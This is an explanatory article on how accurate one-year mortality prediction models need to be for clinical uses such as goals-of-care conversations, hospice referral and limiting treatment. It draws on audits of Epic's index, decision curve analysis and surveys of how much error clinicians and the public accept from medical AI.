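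In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson replied that most of the studies had tested the company's first-generation models, and that hospitals can adapt some current ones to their own patients. This is a fair point about the tools in general, but the new validation the spokesperson cited was for the sepsis model, so it doesn't show that the mortality index has improved.

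Some simpler tools have kept their accuracy in new places. The Walter Index, developed in the United States, estimates an older patient's risk of dying within twelve months of a hospital stay. In *External Validation of the Walter Index for Posthospitalization Mortality Prediction*, Avelino-Silva, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied it to 2,780 similar patients in Brazil, all aged 70 or over, and found its accuracy comparable to that in the original American group. In *Geriatric End-of-Life Screening Tool Prediction of 6-Month Mortality in Older Patients*, Haimovich, Burke and colleagues (2024) report that their tool for predicting death within six months also stayed accurate on 82,371 emergency department visits not used to build it. It gave a risk of 30% or more for 11.6% of the visits.

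### Patients for whom the scores are less reliable

A model can be accurate on average but do poorly for some patients. At Stanford, the Epic index was less accurate for older cancer patients, with an AUC of 0.81 for those aged 22 to 60, 0.72 for ages 61 to 72, and 0.70 for ages 73 and over. The Stanford model's AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.85. The index had almost the same AUC for men and women. Only 32 of the patients were Black, and the index's AUC for them could be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.94, so the study can't show whether the index works as well for Black patients as for others.

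Doctors at Stanford had also considered using the index to choose patients for advance care planning conversations. Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, audited it first, in primary care and on the hospital's cancer and general medical wards. Waiting to see which patients died would have taken a year or more, so they instead asked the treating clinicians the surprise question, which is whether they would be surprised if the patient died within a year (two years in primary care). If the clinician answered no, they counted the patient as one the index should flag. The audit therefore measures how well the index agrees with clinicians, not how well it predicts death.

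Measured this way, the index missed most patients. At the cut-off of 45, it flagged 28 of the 105 patients on the cancer wards whose death would not have surprised their oncologist, a sensitivity of 27%. Its sensitivity on the general wards was 20%. A Stanford model for hospital inpatients, which uses 13,189 inputs compared with the index's 46, had sensitivities of 89% and 69% respectively, but it also flagged far more patients, including 75% of everyone on the cancer wards. The comparison favours the Stanford model because clinicians could see its flags when they answered, and one of the two oncologists sometimes looked at them when judging patients with rarer cancers.

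The index's scores on the cancer wards, read as percentages, added up to about 35 expected deaths. Doctors said they would not be surprised if 105 of the patients died, three times as many. Lu and colleagues conclude that the index underpredicts relative to clinicians. It may still predict the number of deaths correctly, because doctors often give that answer about patients who then live for years. If only about 35 patients died, the index's total would have been right.

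When other researchers compared the index with actual deaths, its scores looked too high, if anything. In the Southeast, 22% of people with scores of 45 or more died. Half of the Stanford outpatients with metastatic cancer had scores above 31, and 23% of the whole group died. Patients on a ward are sicker than outpatients, so the index may still score them too low, but the audit can't show whether it does.

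The audit is more useful for comparing age groups. In primary care, at the cut-off of 15, the index flagged 13 of the 16 patients over 90 whom clinicians thought might die, but only 1 of 10 such patients in their sixties and 1 of 15 in their seventies. Part of that gap may arise because clinicians were asked about the next two years, while the index predicts only one year ahead. But a clinic that used the index to choose whom to talk to would mostly talk to very old people and overlook younger ones who were seriously ill.

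Lu and colleagues also found lower sensitivity for Hispanic or Latino patients whose race the record listed as "Other". On the cancer wards it was 9%, against 27% for all patients, and for the men in this group it was zero. The group is very small, and race and ethnicity in medical records often don't match what patients say about themselves. The result justifies repeating the audit with more patients, but it doesn't prove that the index is biased. The audit took 115 hours of staff time over eight to ten months, which may explain why few hospitals do one.

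An audit of this kind only checks the groups that someone thought to list. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that searches for badly calibrated groups without such a list. The test uses some of the patients to train several models to predict where the mortality model's risks will be too low or too high. It then sorts the remaining patients by predicted error and adds up their actual errors in that order. If the running total climbs higher than chance could explain, the mortality model is wrong for some group of patients.

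Researchers trained a one-year mortality model on 250,000 patients of Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital, using diagnosis codes and 31 demographic variables. They then used a new test to look for groups in which the predicted risk was off by more than 2.5 percentage points. They found strong evidence that the model underestimated some patients' risk, and no good evidence that it overestimated anyone's. The underestimated patients were under 60 and had a predicted risk above 40%. Across 40 repeats with different random samples of patients, the new test detected the problem in up to 100%, more than five times as often as the other methods they tried. Those methods included the standard check, which compares predicted and observed deaths in bands of predicted risk, so a hospital that relied on it would probably have missed the problem.

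How much this matters depends on how the hospital uses the model. If the alert threshold were 30%, a 50-year-old with a predicted risk of 45% and a true risk of 55% would trigger an alert despite the error. At a threshold like the 47.8% in the Sherbrooke simulation, the same patient would not trigger one. If a doctor used the prediction to discuss prognosis, the patient would get too hopeful an answer.

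### How well doctors predict death

A model can be useful without being perfect, so its errors should be compared with those doctors make without it. The surprise question is the most common way to measure clinicians' judgment, but its accuracy varies widely. Lu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 16 studies that used the question to predict death within a year. Sensitivity ranged from 12% to 93%, specificity from 14% to 98%, and PPV from 15% to 79%. The AUC ranged from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.82. An average across these studies would describe few real clinics. Accuracy probably varies for the same reasons it does for models, because both the patients and the people answering differ. A doctor who has treated a patient for ten years has much more information than one who met the patient that morning. Clinicians may also set different thresholds for "surprised", which would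 raise either sensitivity or specificity and lower the other.

Doctors usually overestimate how long a patient will live. Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont reported in 2000 that doctors who referred 468 patients to hospice programmes in Chicago overestimated the patients' survival by a factor of about five on average. Most of those patients died within weeks, so the figure shouldn't be applied to predictions about a year. The finding is compatible with the Stanford audit, in which doctors said that death would not surprise them for far more patients than the index predicted would die. A doctor can accept that a patient might die this year and still expect the patient to live for several more years.

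*Updating the International Early Warning Score with frailty and comparing to gestalt* compared scoring rules based on vital signs with the overall impressions of ambulance crews, nurses and doctors for 774 emergency patients. For predicting critical illness within three days, the nurses had an AUC of 0.84 and the doctors 0.83, while the scoring rules had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.69. Experienced staff can see a patient's colour, breathing and distress, most of which very simple rules miss. This advantage may not carry over to predictions for a full year, where the patient's illnesses and history matter more than how they look on arrival. All the estimates, including the clinicians', were well below the actual rate of death within 28 days, which fits the view that clinicians are too optimistic. However, the clinicians may have been thinking of the next three days.

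There is less evidence comparing how well doctors and models predict death within a year for the same patients. Gensheimer and colleagues report that an earlier version of the Stanford cancer model was about as accurate as the patients' own doctors. But that version was built for one disease at one hospital, and the Epic index's AUC is 0.09 lower than the later Stanford version's, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a general-purpose index would also match its oncologists.

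Researchers have also compared doctors with a newer type of system, though only for predicting death over shorter periods. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, a software agent that chooses which parts of a patient's record to read, one at a time, and gives a probability of death after each. The researchers tested it on emergency patients with any of eight serious conditions, including sepsis, brain haemorrhage and pneumonia, using only what the record contained eight hours after arrival. Over about 8,600 cases, the AUC was 0.87 for death within 30 days and 0.85 within 90 days.

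Bao and colleagues then gave 72 of these cases to three intensive care clinicians. They deliberately included many that the agent had got wrong: its 90-day prediction was mistaken in 33 of the 72 (46%), compared with 26% overall. The clinicians received all the records available to the agent, 124 for a typical case, of which the agent had read about half. To correct for the choice of cases, the researchers gave each one the weight it would have had in the full set. With this correction, the agent's AUC at 30 days was 0.90, and the clinicians' ranged from 0.88 to 0.93. At 90 days, the agent's AUC was 0.84, and the clinicians' ranged from 0.82 to 0.89. The agent's requests took about two seconds per case, and a clinician's prediction took about three and a half minutes.

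The agent was therefore roughly as good as these three clinicians at this task. With only 72 cases, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction. The clinicians also worked only from records, without the bedside impressions that helped the nurses and doctors in the emergency study, so a doctor on the ward might do better. It is also easier to predict whether someone with a brain haemorrhage will survive the next month than whether someone with heart failure will survive the next year.

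The agent got the 90-day outcome wrong in 33 cases, and in 20 of them at least two of the three clinicians were wrong too. The record at eight hours probably didn't contain enough to tell whether those patients would live, so a better model or clinician might not have done much better.

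## How accurate must a prediction be for each clinical use?

A model can predict death as well as a patient's own doctors and still be too inaccurate for a particular use. How accurate it must be depends on how common death is among the patients it scores, and on how the harm of a needless action compares with the benefit of a warranted one.

### How the base rate sets the PPV

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, and a health system uses it to score 1,000 older adults, of whom 30 (3%) will die within the year. The model flags 21 of the 30, but it also flags 97 of the 970 survivors. Only 21 of the 118 flagged people die, so the PPV is 18%.

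If a cancer clinic uses the same model on 1,000 patients, of whom 200 (20%) will die, it flags 140 who die and 80 who survive, so the PPV is now 64%. Both death rates are realistic. Patel and colleagues reviewed tests of Epic's index in which 2.7% of older adults in the Southeast and 23.2% of Stanford patients with metastatic cancer died within the year.

This calculation is quicker with odds, the number of deaths for each survivor. The odds of death among flagged people are the whole group's odds multiplied by sensitivity/(1 − specificity), which is 0.7/0.1 = 7 here. In the first group, the odds rise from 3/97 to about 0.22, a risk of 18%. In the second, they rise from 20/80 to 1.75, a risk of 64%. For half of the flagged people in the first group to die, the multiplier would have to be about 32, which requires a specificity of nearly 98% at the same sensitivity.

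A model's sensitivity and specificity change between patient groups. A high score on Epic's index multiplied the odds of death by about ten in the Southeast but only by about two in the Stanford clinic. A hospital therefore needs its own sensitivity, specificity and death rate for this calculation.

### Deriving the threshold from the harms

Whether a PPV of 18% is good enough depends on what the hospital does with the flag. Let p be a patient's risk of dying within the year. Suppose that acting, for example by offering a goals-of-care conversation, does an amount of good B if the patient is going to die and an amount of harm H if not. Acting is worthwhile on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which is the same as

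p/(1 − p) > H/B.

The decision threshold t is the risk at which the expected benefit of offering the conversation equals the expected harm, so t/(1 − t) = H/B, where H is the harm of a needless conversation and B is the benefit of a warranted one. If missing a warranted conversation is nine times as bad as holding a needless one, H/B is 1/9 and t is 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, t is 50%. The 79-year-old woman with a 38% risk has odds of 0.61, so her physician should offer the conversation unless H is more than about 0.6 times B.

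A person's choices can also be used to infer their values. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. This threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

Model builders often choose a threshold by a statistical rule instead, such as maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* argues against this, because the rule in effect puts the threshold at the base rate. For the older adults above, that would mean acting on any risk over 3%, whether the action was a conversation or stopping chemotherapy. Clinicians can set thresholds based on harms, but they won't all agree. When researchers asked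 clinicians in several countries how likely cancer must be to justify extensive surgery for an ovarian tumour, the answers ranged from 5% to 40%.

The threshold also depends on how well the action works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth taking only if the patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If the drug cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%. The benefit of a goals-of-care conversation is harder to measure, because the conversation is meant to help patients get care that fits their wishes rather than to prevent death, and many patients would have had the conversation anyway.

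### Net benefit

Once a hospital has a threshold, it can put true and false positives on one scale. For n patients, TP true positives and FP false positives,

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

The last factor, H/B, converts needless actions into the number of warranted ones they cancel out. For the 1,000 older adults, TP/n is 0.021 and FP/n is 0.097. At a threshold of 10%, net benefit is 0.021 − 0.097/9, or about +0.010, which is equivalent to finding 10 people who will die per 1,000 patients, with no false alarms. At a threshold of 25%, it is 0.021 − 0.097/3, or about −0.011, so the hospital would do better without the model. The same flags therefore help if the hospital uses them to prompt a conversation that does little harm, but do damage if it uses them for an action with three times as much harm relative to its benefit.

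The table compares the two groups, and adds the net benefit of acting for everyone without any model.

| | 3% die | 20% die |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged, per 1,000 | 118 | 220 |
| PPV | 18% | 64% |
| Share of unflagged people who die | 1.0% | 7.7% |
| Net benefit of the flags at t = 10% | +0.010 | +0.131 |
| Net benefit of the flags at t = 25% | −0.011 | +0.113 |
| Net benefit of acting for everyone at t = 10% | −0.078 | +0.111 |

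By this formula, acting on the flags is better than doing nothing exactly when the PPV is above the threshold, and better than acting for everyone exactly when the death rate among unflagged people is below it. The flags are therefore useful for thresholds between 1% and 18% in the first group, and between about 8% and 64% in the second. In a clinic where a fifth of the patients die within the year, a team that thinks a 5% risk of death justifies a conversation would do better to talk to everyone than to use the model.

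If the software shows a risk instead of a yes-or-no flag, the hospital can raise the cut-off for uses where a false alarm is worse. This flags fewer people, and a larger share of them die. Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 to compare models across thresholds. A decision curve plots a model's net benefit at each threshold, using that threshold as the cut-off, alongside lines for acting on everyone and on no one. Vickers and colleagues say that clinicians should first agree on a reasonable range of thresholds, then see which line is highest across it. Some researchers instead look for the range in which their model has the highest net benefit, then recommend that range to patients.

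Few developers run the analysis. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of models that predict death after heart surgery, reports that it is still uncommon in that field. One large comparison on a national database did include the analysis, and machine learning had only a modest advantage over the established score.

### Why wrong risks break the reasoning

All of this assumes that a patient with a predicted risk of 20% really has a risk of about 20%. AUC doesn't measure this, because halving every predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged.

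*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from heart disease. Two British scores for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease had nearly the same AUC in a test on two million patients, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham score. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but the Framingham score overestimated risk. With treatment starting at the usual threshold of 20% risk, QRISK2 selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the Framingham score selected 206. Doctors using the Framingham score would have treated almost twice as many men, many of them below the threshold.

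Epic's index shows the same problem for one-year mortality. Suppose a health system in the Southeast, where the index's AUC is 0.82, reads the scores as percentages and uses them for an action with a threshold of 45%. It acts on the 6,100 people with scores of 45 or more, but only 22% of them die within a year, so the net benefit is about −0.012. If the system knows that the true figure is 22%, it can use the same list for an action with a threshold of 10%, and the net benefit is about +0.004 with the same AUC.

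Poor calibration has several causes. A model that learned from the sick patients of a university hospital tends to overestimate risk in a community hospital, and patients and treatments also change over time. An overfitted model, one too complex for the amount of data it learned from, tends to give risks that are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. The simplest repair is to add or subtract a constant in the model's sum before converting it to a risk, which shifts every risk without changing their order. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggestion that a hospital needs at least 200 patients who died and 200 who lived to check calibration properly. If 3% of patients die within a year, the hospital would have to follow about 6,700 people.

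Poor calibration doesn't always lead to a worse decision, because an error in predicted risk matters only if it moves a patient across the threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* tested a model for ovarian tumours and found 23% more cancers than the model had predicted. Using the model still had a higher net benefit than giving everyone or no one extensive surgery, at every threshold between 5% and 40%. A hospital that always flags the tenth of its patients with the highest predicted risk can ignore calibration when choosing them, since only the ranking matters. It still needs their true risks to know whether flagging them does any good.

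### The Sherbrooke decision analysis

Taseen and Ethier applied this kind of analysis to one-year mortality models before their hospital had installed any of them. They compared four models that a computer could run within minutes of admission. Three were random forests with 244, 12 and 4 inputs, and the fourth was their local version of mHOMR, the nine-item score from Ontario. They trained the models on admissions from 2011 to 2016 and tested them on admissions from July 2017 to June 2018. They left out the year in between so no outcome in the training data came from the test period.

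The measure of success was the code status orders that the alerts were meant to prompt. Of the 22,034 eligible stays, 3,773 were for patients who died within a year of admission, and 1,174 of those (31%) had no order. These patients were about nine years younger on average than those with an order, and were more often in hospital for planned admissions or surgery.

In a conventional decision analysis, a patient without an alert gets no action, which would be unrealistic here because physicians already talk to many patients unprompted. Taseen and Ethier therefore ran a second version in which an alert always leads to an order and a patient without an alert gets whatever care they actually got. All four models gave alerts for 10% of stays, so the alerts required the same amount of staff time for each.

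Taseen and Ethier also needed a value for H/B. The threshold was based on staff time and did not reflect how harmful a needless conversation was, so they estimated H/B from clinicians' decisions. Under usual care, physicians recorded 2,599 orders for patients who died within the year and 5,049 for patients who survived it, or about 1.9 needless orders for each warranted one. Taseen and Ethier took this to mean that clinicians see a missed conversation as 1.9 times as harmful as a needless one. By the formula above, that gives a threshold of about 34%.

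The table gives their results. The two columns of extra orders come from converting their benefit and harm figures into orders per 1,000 stays.

| Model | PPV | Sensitivity | Extra warranted orders | Extra needless orders | Alerts per extra warranted order | Net benefit over usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 244 inputs | 63% | 37% | 18 | 16 | 5.4 | +0.0099 |
| 12 inputs | 50% | 29% | 12 | 19 | 8.4 | +0.0020 |
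| mHOMR | 48% | 28% | 9 | 20 | 10.7 | −0.0011 |
| 4 inputs | 44% | 26% | 9 | 23 | 10.9 | −0.0025 |

The model with 244 inputs, including diagnoses, was clearly the best. If every alert had led to an order, the share of dying patients with an order would have risen from 69% to almost 80%. The models with 12 and 9 inputs had almost the same AUC (0.80 and 0.79), but one was slightly better than usual care and the other slightly worse.

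That last difference is sensitive to the figure of 1.9. If clinicians thought a missed conversation was 2.5 times as harmful as a needless one, mHOMR would also be better than usual care. The figure is probably too low, because it is an average over all the patients whom physicians chose to talk to. A threshold describes a patient about whom they are undecided, whose risk is presumably lower than the average. The result for the largest model is much less sensitive to the harm ratio, because that model would beat usual care even if a needless conversation were as harmful as a missed one.

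The benefit also varied between the two hospital sites, and the AUC did not reflect the difference. The largest model had an AUC of 0.85 at both sites, but it took 4.4 alerts to gain one warranted order at the first and 11 at the second, where physicians already recorded code status more often. The model with four inputs had an AUC of 0.77 at both sites, but it took 8.8 alerts at the first and 114 at the second. At the second site, it would have produced 456 alerts in a year, only four of them for a dying patient without an order.

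The main weakness of the analysis is that it assumes physicians act on every alert. Taseen and Ethier's simulation of random alerts shows the problem, because under this assumption even random alerts would produce some warranted orders. In practice physicians will ignore some alerts, so the real gain would be smaller. A code status order also shows only that somebody asked about resuscitation, so a hurried question would count the same as a long, careful talk.

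### How many flags staff can act on

Taseen and Ethier considered it reasonable to issue alerts for 5% to 20% of stays, or roughly 3 to 12 alerts a day across a network of about 700 acute beds. In that setting, the threshold depends on staff time, and the harms matter only for judging whether acting above it is worthwhile.

Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) calculated how much of a model's benefit is lost when staff time is limited, in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*. They planned to use a one-year mortality model on Stanford's general medicine service to prompt advance care planning, a talk in which patients state their wishes about future care and staff record them. An experienced palliative care nurse read the charts of 178 new patients without seeing the model's scores and answered the "surprise question" of whether she would be surprised if the patient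 died within a year. She answered no for 29% of them, and the researchers counted those patients as needing the talk.

Jung and colleagues based their values on health care costs in the six months after discharge, taken mostly from an older trial of palliative care consultations. A warranted talk saved about $8,500 and a needless one cost about $3,300, which implies a threshold of about 28%. They acknowledge that money is a poor measure of what patients gain, so they reported each result as a share of the benefit the hospital would get if staff followed up every correct flag.

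They then simulated 5,000 days with an average of 9.4 admissions a day. If staff could manage only one talk a day, the hospital got just under half of the possible benefit. With five a day it got nearly all of it, because the service admits fewer than three suitable patients on an average day. Early discharge also reduced the benefit, since 57% of stays lasted three days or less and a talk often has to wait for the family. If arranging a talk took two days on average, the benefit fell to about 75% of the maximum, and if it took four days, to 62.5%. If 30% of patients refused, it fell to just under 75%.

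With more realistic settings combined (10% of patients refuse, the ward has time for three talks a day, and each talk takes two days to arrange), the hospital got about two thirds of the possible benefit. Having a clinic complete half of the missed talks after discharge raised this to 76%, a larger gain than adding one more daily talk on the ward, whatever number the ward started with.

The simulation probably understates the benefit lost to limited time, because it caps only the talks with suitable patients. On a real ward, a needless talk would also use up one of the day's three places. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) gives formulas for the net benefit a hospital can achieve under such a limit. Its example is an intensive care unit with three free beds, where a fourth correct flag adds no benefit. If staff can convert surgical beds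 for very high-risk patients, the hospital recovers some of the lost benefit, but each false positive then does more harm.

### From conversations to hospice

For each use, the table gives the lowest specificity at which acting on the model's flags is better than both acting for everyone and acting for no one, assuming a sensitivity of 70%.

| Harm of a needless action compared with a missed one | Threshold | Specificity needed where 3% die | Specificity needed where 20% die |
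|---|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 10% | 80.5% | 67.5% |
| One third | 25% | 93.5% | 47.5% |
| Equal | 50% | 97.8% | 82.5% |
| Nine times | 90% | 99.8% | 98.1% |

(The figure of 67.5% is higher than the one below it because, when a fifth of patients die and the threshold is only 10%, acting for everyone is already a good policy and the model has to improve on it.)

For a goals-of-care conversation, the evidence suggests a risk threshold between 10% and 35%. The Stanford costs imply 28%, and the behaviour of the Sherbrooke physicians implies 34%. Patients may prefer a lower threshold. Among Sherbrooke patients who had a code status order, most of those with a predicted risk above about 10 to 15% did not want cardiopulmonary resuscitation, which suggests that many people at that level of risk have wishes worth recording. Epic's high-risk group in the Southeast, where 22% died, would meet the patients'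 threshold but not the physicians'. The amount of error clinicians say they would accept may differ from what their behaviour implies.

For a palliative care consultation, the harm of a false positive depends on how short of specialists the hospital is. If the team can see five patients a day and ten are suitable, every needless visit takes a place from someone who needed it. The team should then see the five patients with the highest risks, so the threshold is the risk of the fifth. This threshold will differ between hospitals and between quiet and busy weeks. *Development and Temporal External Validation of a Parsimonious, Interpretable Machine Learning Model*, which describes a model of death within six months of entering long-term care, argues for reporting calibrated risks instead of labels for this reason, so that each facility can choose a threshold that suits its staff, its palliative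 care capacity and the preferences of residents and families.

For hospice, where patients give up treatment aimed at cure, a needless referral may be at least as harmful as a missed one, so the threshold is 50% or higher. The best Sherbrooke model's PPV of 63% would meet that threshold, but it is for death within a year. Its PPV for death within six months, the period that matters for hospice, would be lower.

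### Limiting treatment

When doctors use a prediction to withhold treatment, a false positive means that a patient who would have lived is denied care that might have helped. Vickers and colleagues give the example of palliative surgery for advanced cancer, where patients likely to die within three months would get supportive care instead of an operation. If denying surgery to someone who would have lived is nine times as bad as operating on someone who is about to die, the threshold for withholding surgery is a 90% risk of death. Even where a fifth of patients die, a model with a sensitivity of 70% would then need a specificity of 98.1%, and one in ten of the patients it flagged could still survive. No model described so far has been shown to be that accurate on new patients.

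Doctors sometimes judge that further treatment is futile, meaning that it is very unlikely to work or not worth pursuing, and families often disagree. On one common view, treatment is futile when its chance of doing good is too low. In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can help estimate that chance but cannot settle how low is too low. Any cut-off, such as 1% or 0.1%, is arbitrary, and a patient who will certainly die without treatment may reasonably want to try something with a tiny chance of success.

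They say a model should be at least as accurate as current practice, and that hospitals should check this on local patients because most of the data used to train medical AI comes from the United States. They regard accuracy as necessary but not sufficient. Respect for patients' wishes could rule the model out if patients would rather have relatives decide for them, even knowing that relatives are less accurate. Doctors or courts would remain responsible for every decision.

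Prince and colleagues give a good reason not to demand perfection from a model, despite the objection that nobody should lose treatment because of a fallible forecast. Clinicians already make these judgments, are often wrong about prognosis near the end of life, and can't always explain how they reached their view. Refusing to use a more accurate model would leave the larger error in place.

Matching doctors' accuracy is a weak reason to accept a model, because errors in opposite directions do different harms. Doctors tend to overestimate survival, so their mistakes more often lead to too much treatment. A model that made the same number of mistakes, but split them evenly between overestimates and underestimates, would cause more patients to lose treatment that they could have benefited from.

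Accuracy also becomes hard to measure once doctors act on the predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. Suppose a hospital treats all its patients, 100 with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and 70 of the first group and 40 of the second are alive after six months. A model that predicts survival from the tumour's growth rate has an AUC of 0.65. The hospital then stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, to spare them the side effects, because their prognosis is worse. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and without it only 20 of those 100 patients survive six months. The new policy leads to 20 more deaths, yet the model's AUC rises to 0.75.

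van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. If treatment helps both groups and the hospital starts to reserve it for those with the better prognosis, the AUC cannot fall. Nor does a rise in AUC by itself mean harm. Had the hospital treated nobody before, a rise would have meant that radiotherapy was now helping the slow-growing group.

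A calibration check would reveal the problem in this example, because the model predicts that 60% of patients with fast-growing tumours will die and 80% do. Hospitals usually respond by updating the model on recent data. The updated model would predict 80%, and the extra deaths would become part of the expected prognosis. To avoid this, Prince and colleagues suggest giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients who got treatment despite a poor forecast. This might help at first, but those patients are probably fitter than the rest or have more insistent families, and there will be fewer of them as more doctors follow the model.

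Prince and colleagues note that some decisions doctors describe as futility are really about cost or scarcity. To decide who should get the last intensive care bed, doctors need to know how much the bed would raise each patient's chance of survival. A patient with a 60% risk of death may gain far more from it than one with a 20% risk, or far less. A one-year mortality model doesn't estimate this gain, so even a very high PPV would not be enough to justify withholding treatment.

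## How much error do clinicians, patients and regulators accept?

The harm calculations give a hospital a standard of accuracy, but the people who use a model may expect a different one. When asked, both doctors and the public say medical AI should make fewer mistakes than humans do now. Doctors who receive real mortality alerts are more lenient and agree with most of them, even though many flagged patients outlive the forecast. US and European regulators set no minimum accuracy.

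### What people say in surveys

The best evidence on stated tolerance comes from Sweden, and it concerns emergencies and minor illness, not mortality prediction. Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, mailed a questionnaire in 2025 to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 adults from the general population. About 225 physicians (45%) and 155 members of the public (31%) replied. The questionnaire described three tasks: triage of patients with chest pain, triage of patients with a sore throat, and spotting heart attacks on an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. For each task, respondents read how well people do it now, then gave the largest number of cases that an AI system should be allowed to miss or to refer needlessly. These are the results for chest pain:

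| | Emergencies referred, of 100 | Needless referrals, of 100 other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 84 | 66 |
| Least that physicians would accept from AI | 95 | 50 |
| Least that the public would accept from AI | 100 | 50 |

Both groups also wanted AI to outperform people on the other two tasks.

These answers are hard to turn into a threshold. By the formula in the last section, someone who would accept any number of needless referrals to avoid one missed emergency has a threshold of zero and should want every patient referred. The Swedish public wanted no missed emergencies but also fewer needless referrals, so their answers describe the performance they would like, not how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed case. Arvidsson says in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that an AI that called everyone sick would never miss a serious disease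 but would be useless.

A good mortality model could almost meet the physicians' standard for chest pain. If the scores of patients who die and patients who survive form two bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.85, like the largest one at Sherbrooke, has a sensitivity of about 93% at a specificity of 50%. But at Sherbrooke's death rate it would flag about 573 of every 1,000 stays, and more than 70% of those patients would survive the year. That many false alarms might be acceptable for chest pain, where a missed heart attack can kill within hours, but they make little sense for a prompt to discuss care, because staff couldn't hold that many conversations and a doctor who misses one prompt often has months to raise the subject.

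Some of this strictness may not be specific to AI. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, a survey of Dutch family doctors, asked what rate of missed heart attacks and unstable angina they would accept, with no AI involved. Most chose a rate between 0.1% and 1.0%, while the estimated actual rate was 0.5% to 5.0%. Doctors evidently want a lower miss rate than they achieve themselves. Arvidsson and colleagues asked only what an AI may miss, so their survey can't distinguish distrust of AI from a wish for better triage by anyone.

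A small Danish poll asked about both people and machines, again on a task unrelated to predicting death. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, polled staff in a Copenhagen radiology department that had just started using software to diagnose osteoarthritis from knee X-rays. The software had misdiagnosed its first patient, and the team was surprised at how sceptical this made them. At a morning conference, they asked what error rate was acceptable for human readers of these images, and then for AI. The average answers were 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI.

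The poll is weak evidence for a double standard. It rests on 44 people, who may have included secretaries and administrators as well as radiologists, and everyone answered the question about human readers first. Lenskjold and colleagues also excluded one person who would have accepted 30% errors from people and 80% from AI. With that person included, the averages would be about 11.7% for people and 8.4% for AI, a smaller gap. In an earlier test, the software made errors on 13% of images and human readers on 10% to 14%. The staff's limit would therefore have ruled out software that was about as accurate as the human readers.

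An acceptable error rate is also harder to define for mortality. A knee X-ray either shows osteoarthritis or it doesn't, though experts sometimes disagree, but a predicted 38% risk of death isn't a mistake just because the patient survives. *Does improving diagnostic accuracy increase AI adoption?* puts the performance that diagnostic AI needs for meaningful public acceptance at 95% or more. That threshold would not be a useful test for one-year mortality, because a rule that flags nobody can meet it where deaths are rare.

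Clinicians' stated trust doesn't closely follow the evidence either. The Swedish physicians trusted chat-based AI tools about as much as AI that interprets ECGs, according to the University of Gothenburg, although software for reading ECGs has been in use for decades. *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that, of 204 American oncologists surveyed, fewer than half were familiar with clinical decision models and three quarters didn't know where to get suitable training. Many clinicians have probably never had reason to think about what error rate they would accept.

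### What clinicians and patients want from mortality tools

Clinicians who discuss mortality tools in interviews ask for evidence of accuracy but seldom name a figure. In *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)*, Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 oncologists, nurses, nurse practitioners and social workers before their cancer clinics introduced ALERT, which estimates the risk that a patient with an advanced solid cancer will die within six months so that clinicians can start a conversation in time. Most liked the idea, and one social worker thought it might temper the optimism of oncologists who had grown close to their patients.

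The clinicians whom Krishnamurthy and colleagues interviewed wanted to know how the developers had built and tested the model, and how it would keep up with new treatments. One oncologist wanted to "see data on its actual accuracy" before changing any decision. The paper doesn't report what error rate any of them would accept, and none of the published sample interview questions asks about one. Oncology clinicians also differ a lot in whether they find false alarms or missed patients harder to tolerate, so a single acceptable error rate might not have meant much.

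The clinicians were more specific about what happens after an error. One worried about telling a patient a statistic and then seeing the patient die sooner than predicted. A nurse practitioner pictured an alert in the record that a surgeon could dismiss if it didn't apply. Clinicians could reasonably accept many more errors in predictions that only a doctor sees, because a wrong one may waste only a few seconds, while a wrong prediction passed on to a patient can take away their hope or their trust in the doctor. Discussing interviews with oncology clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania, Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* similarly says that how clinicians use these tools with patients matters as much as the programming.

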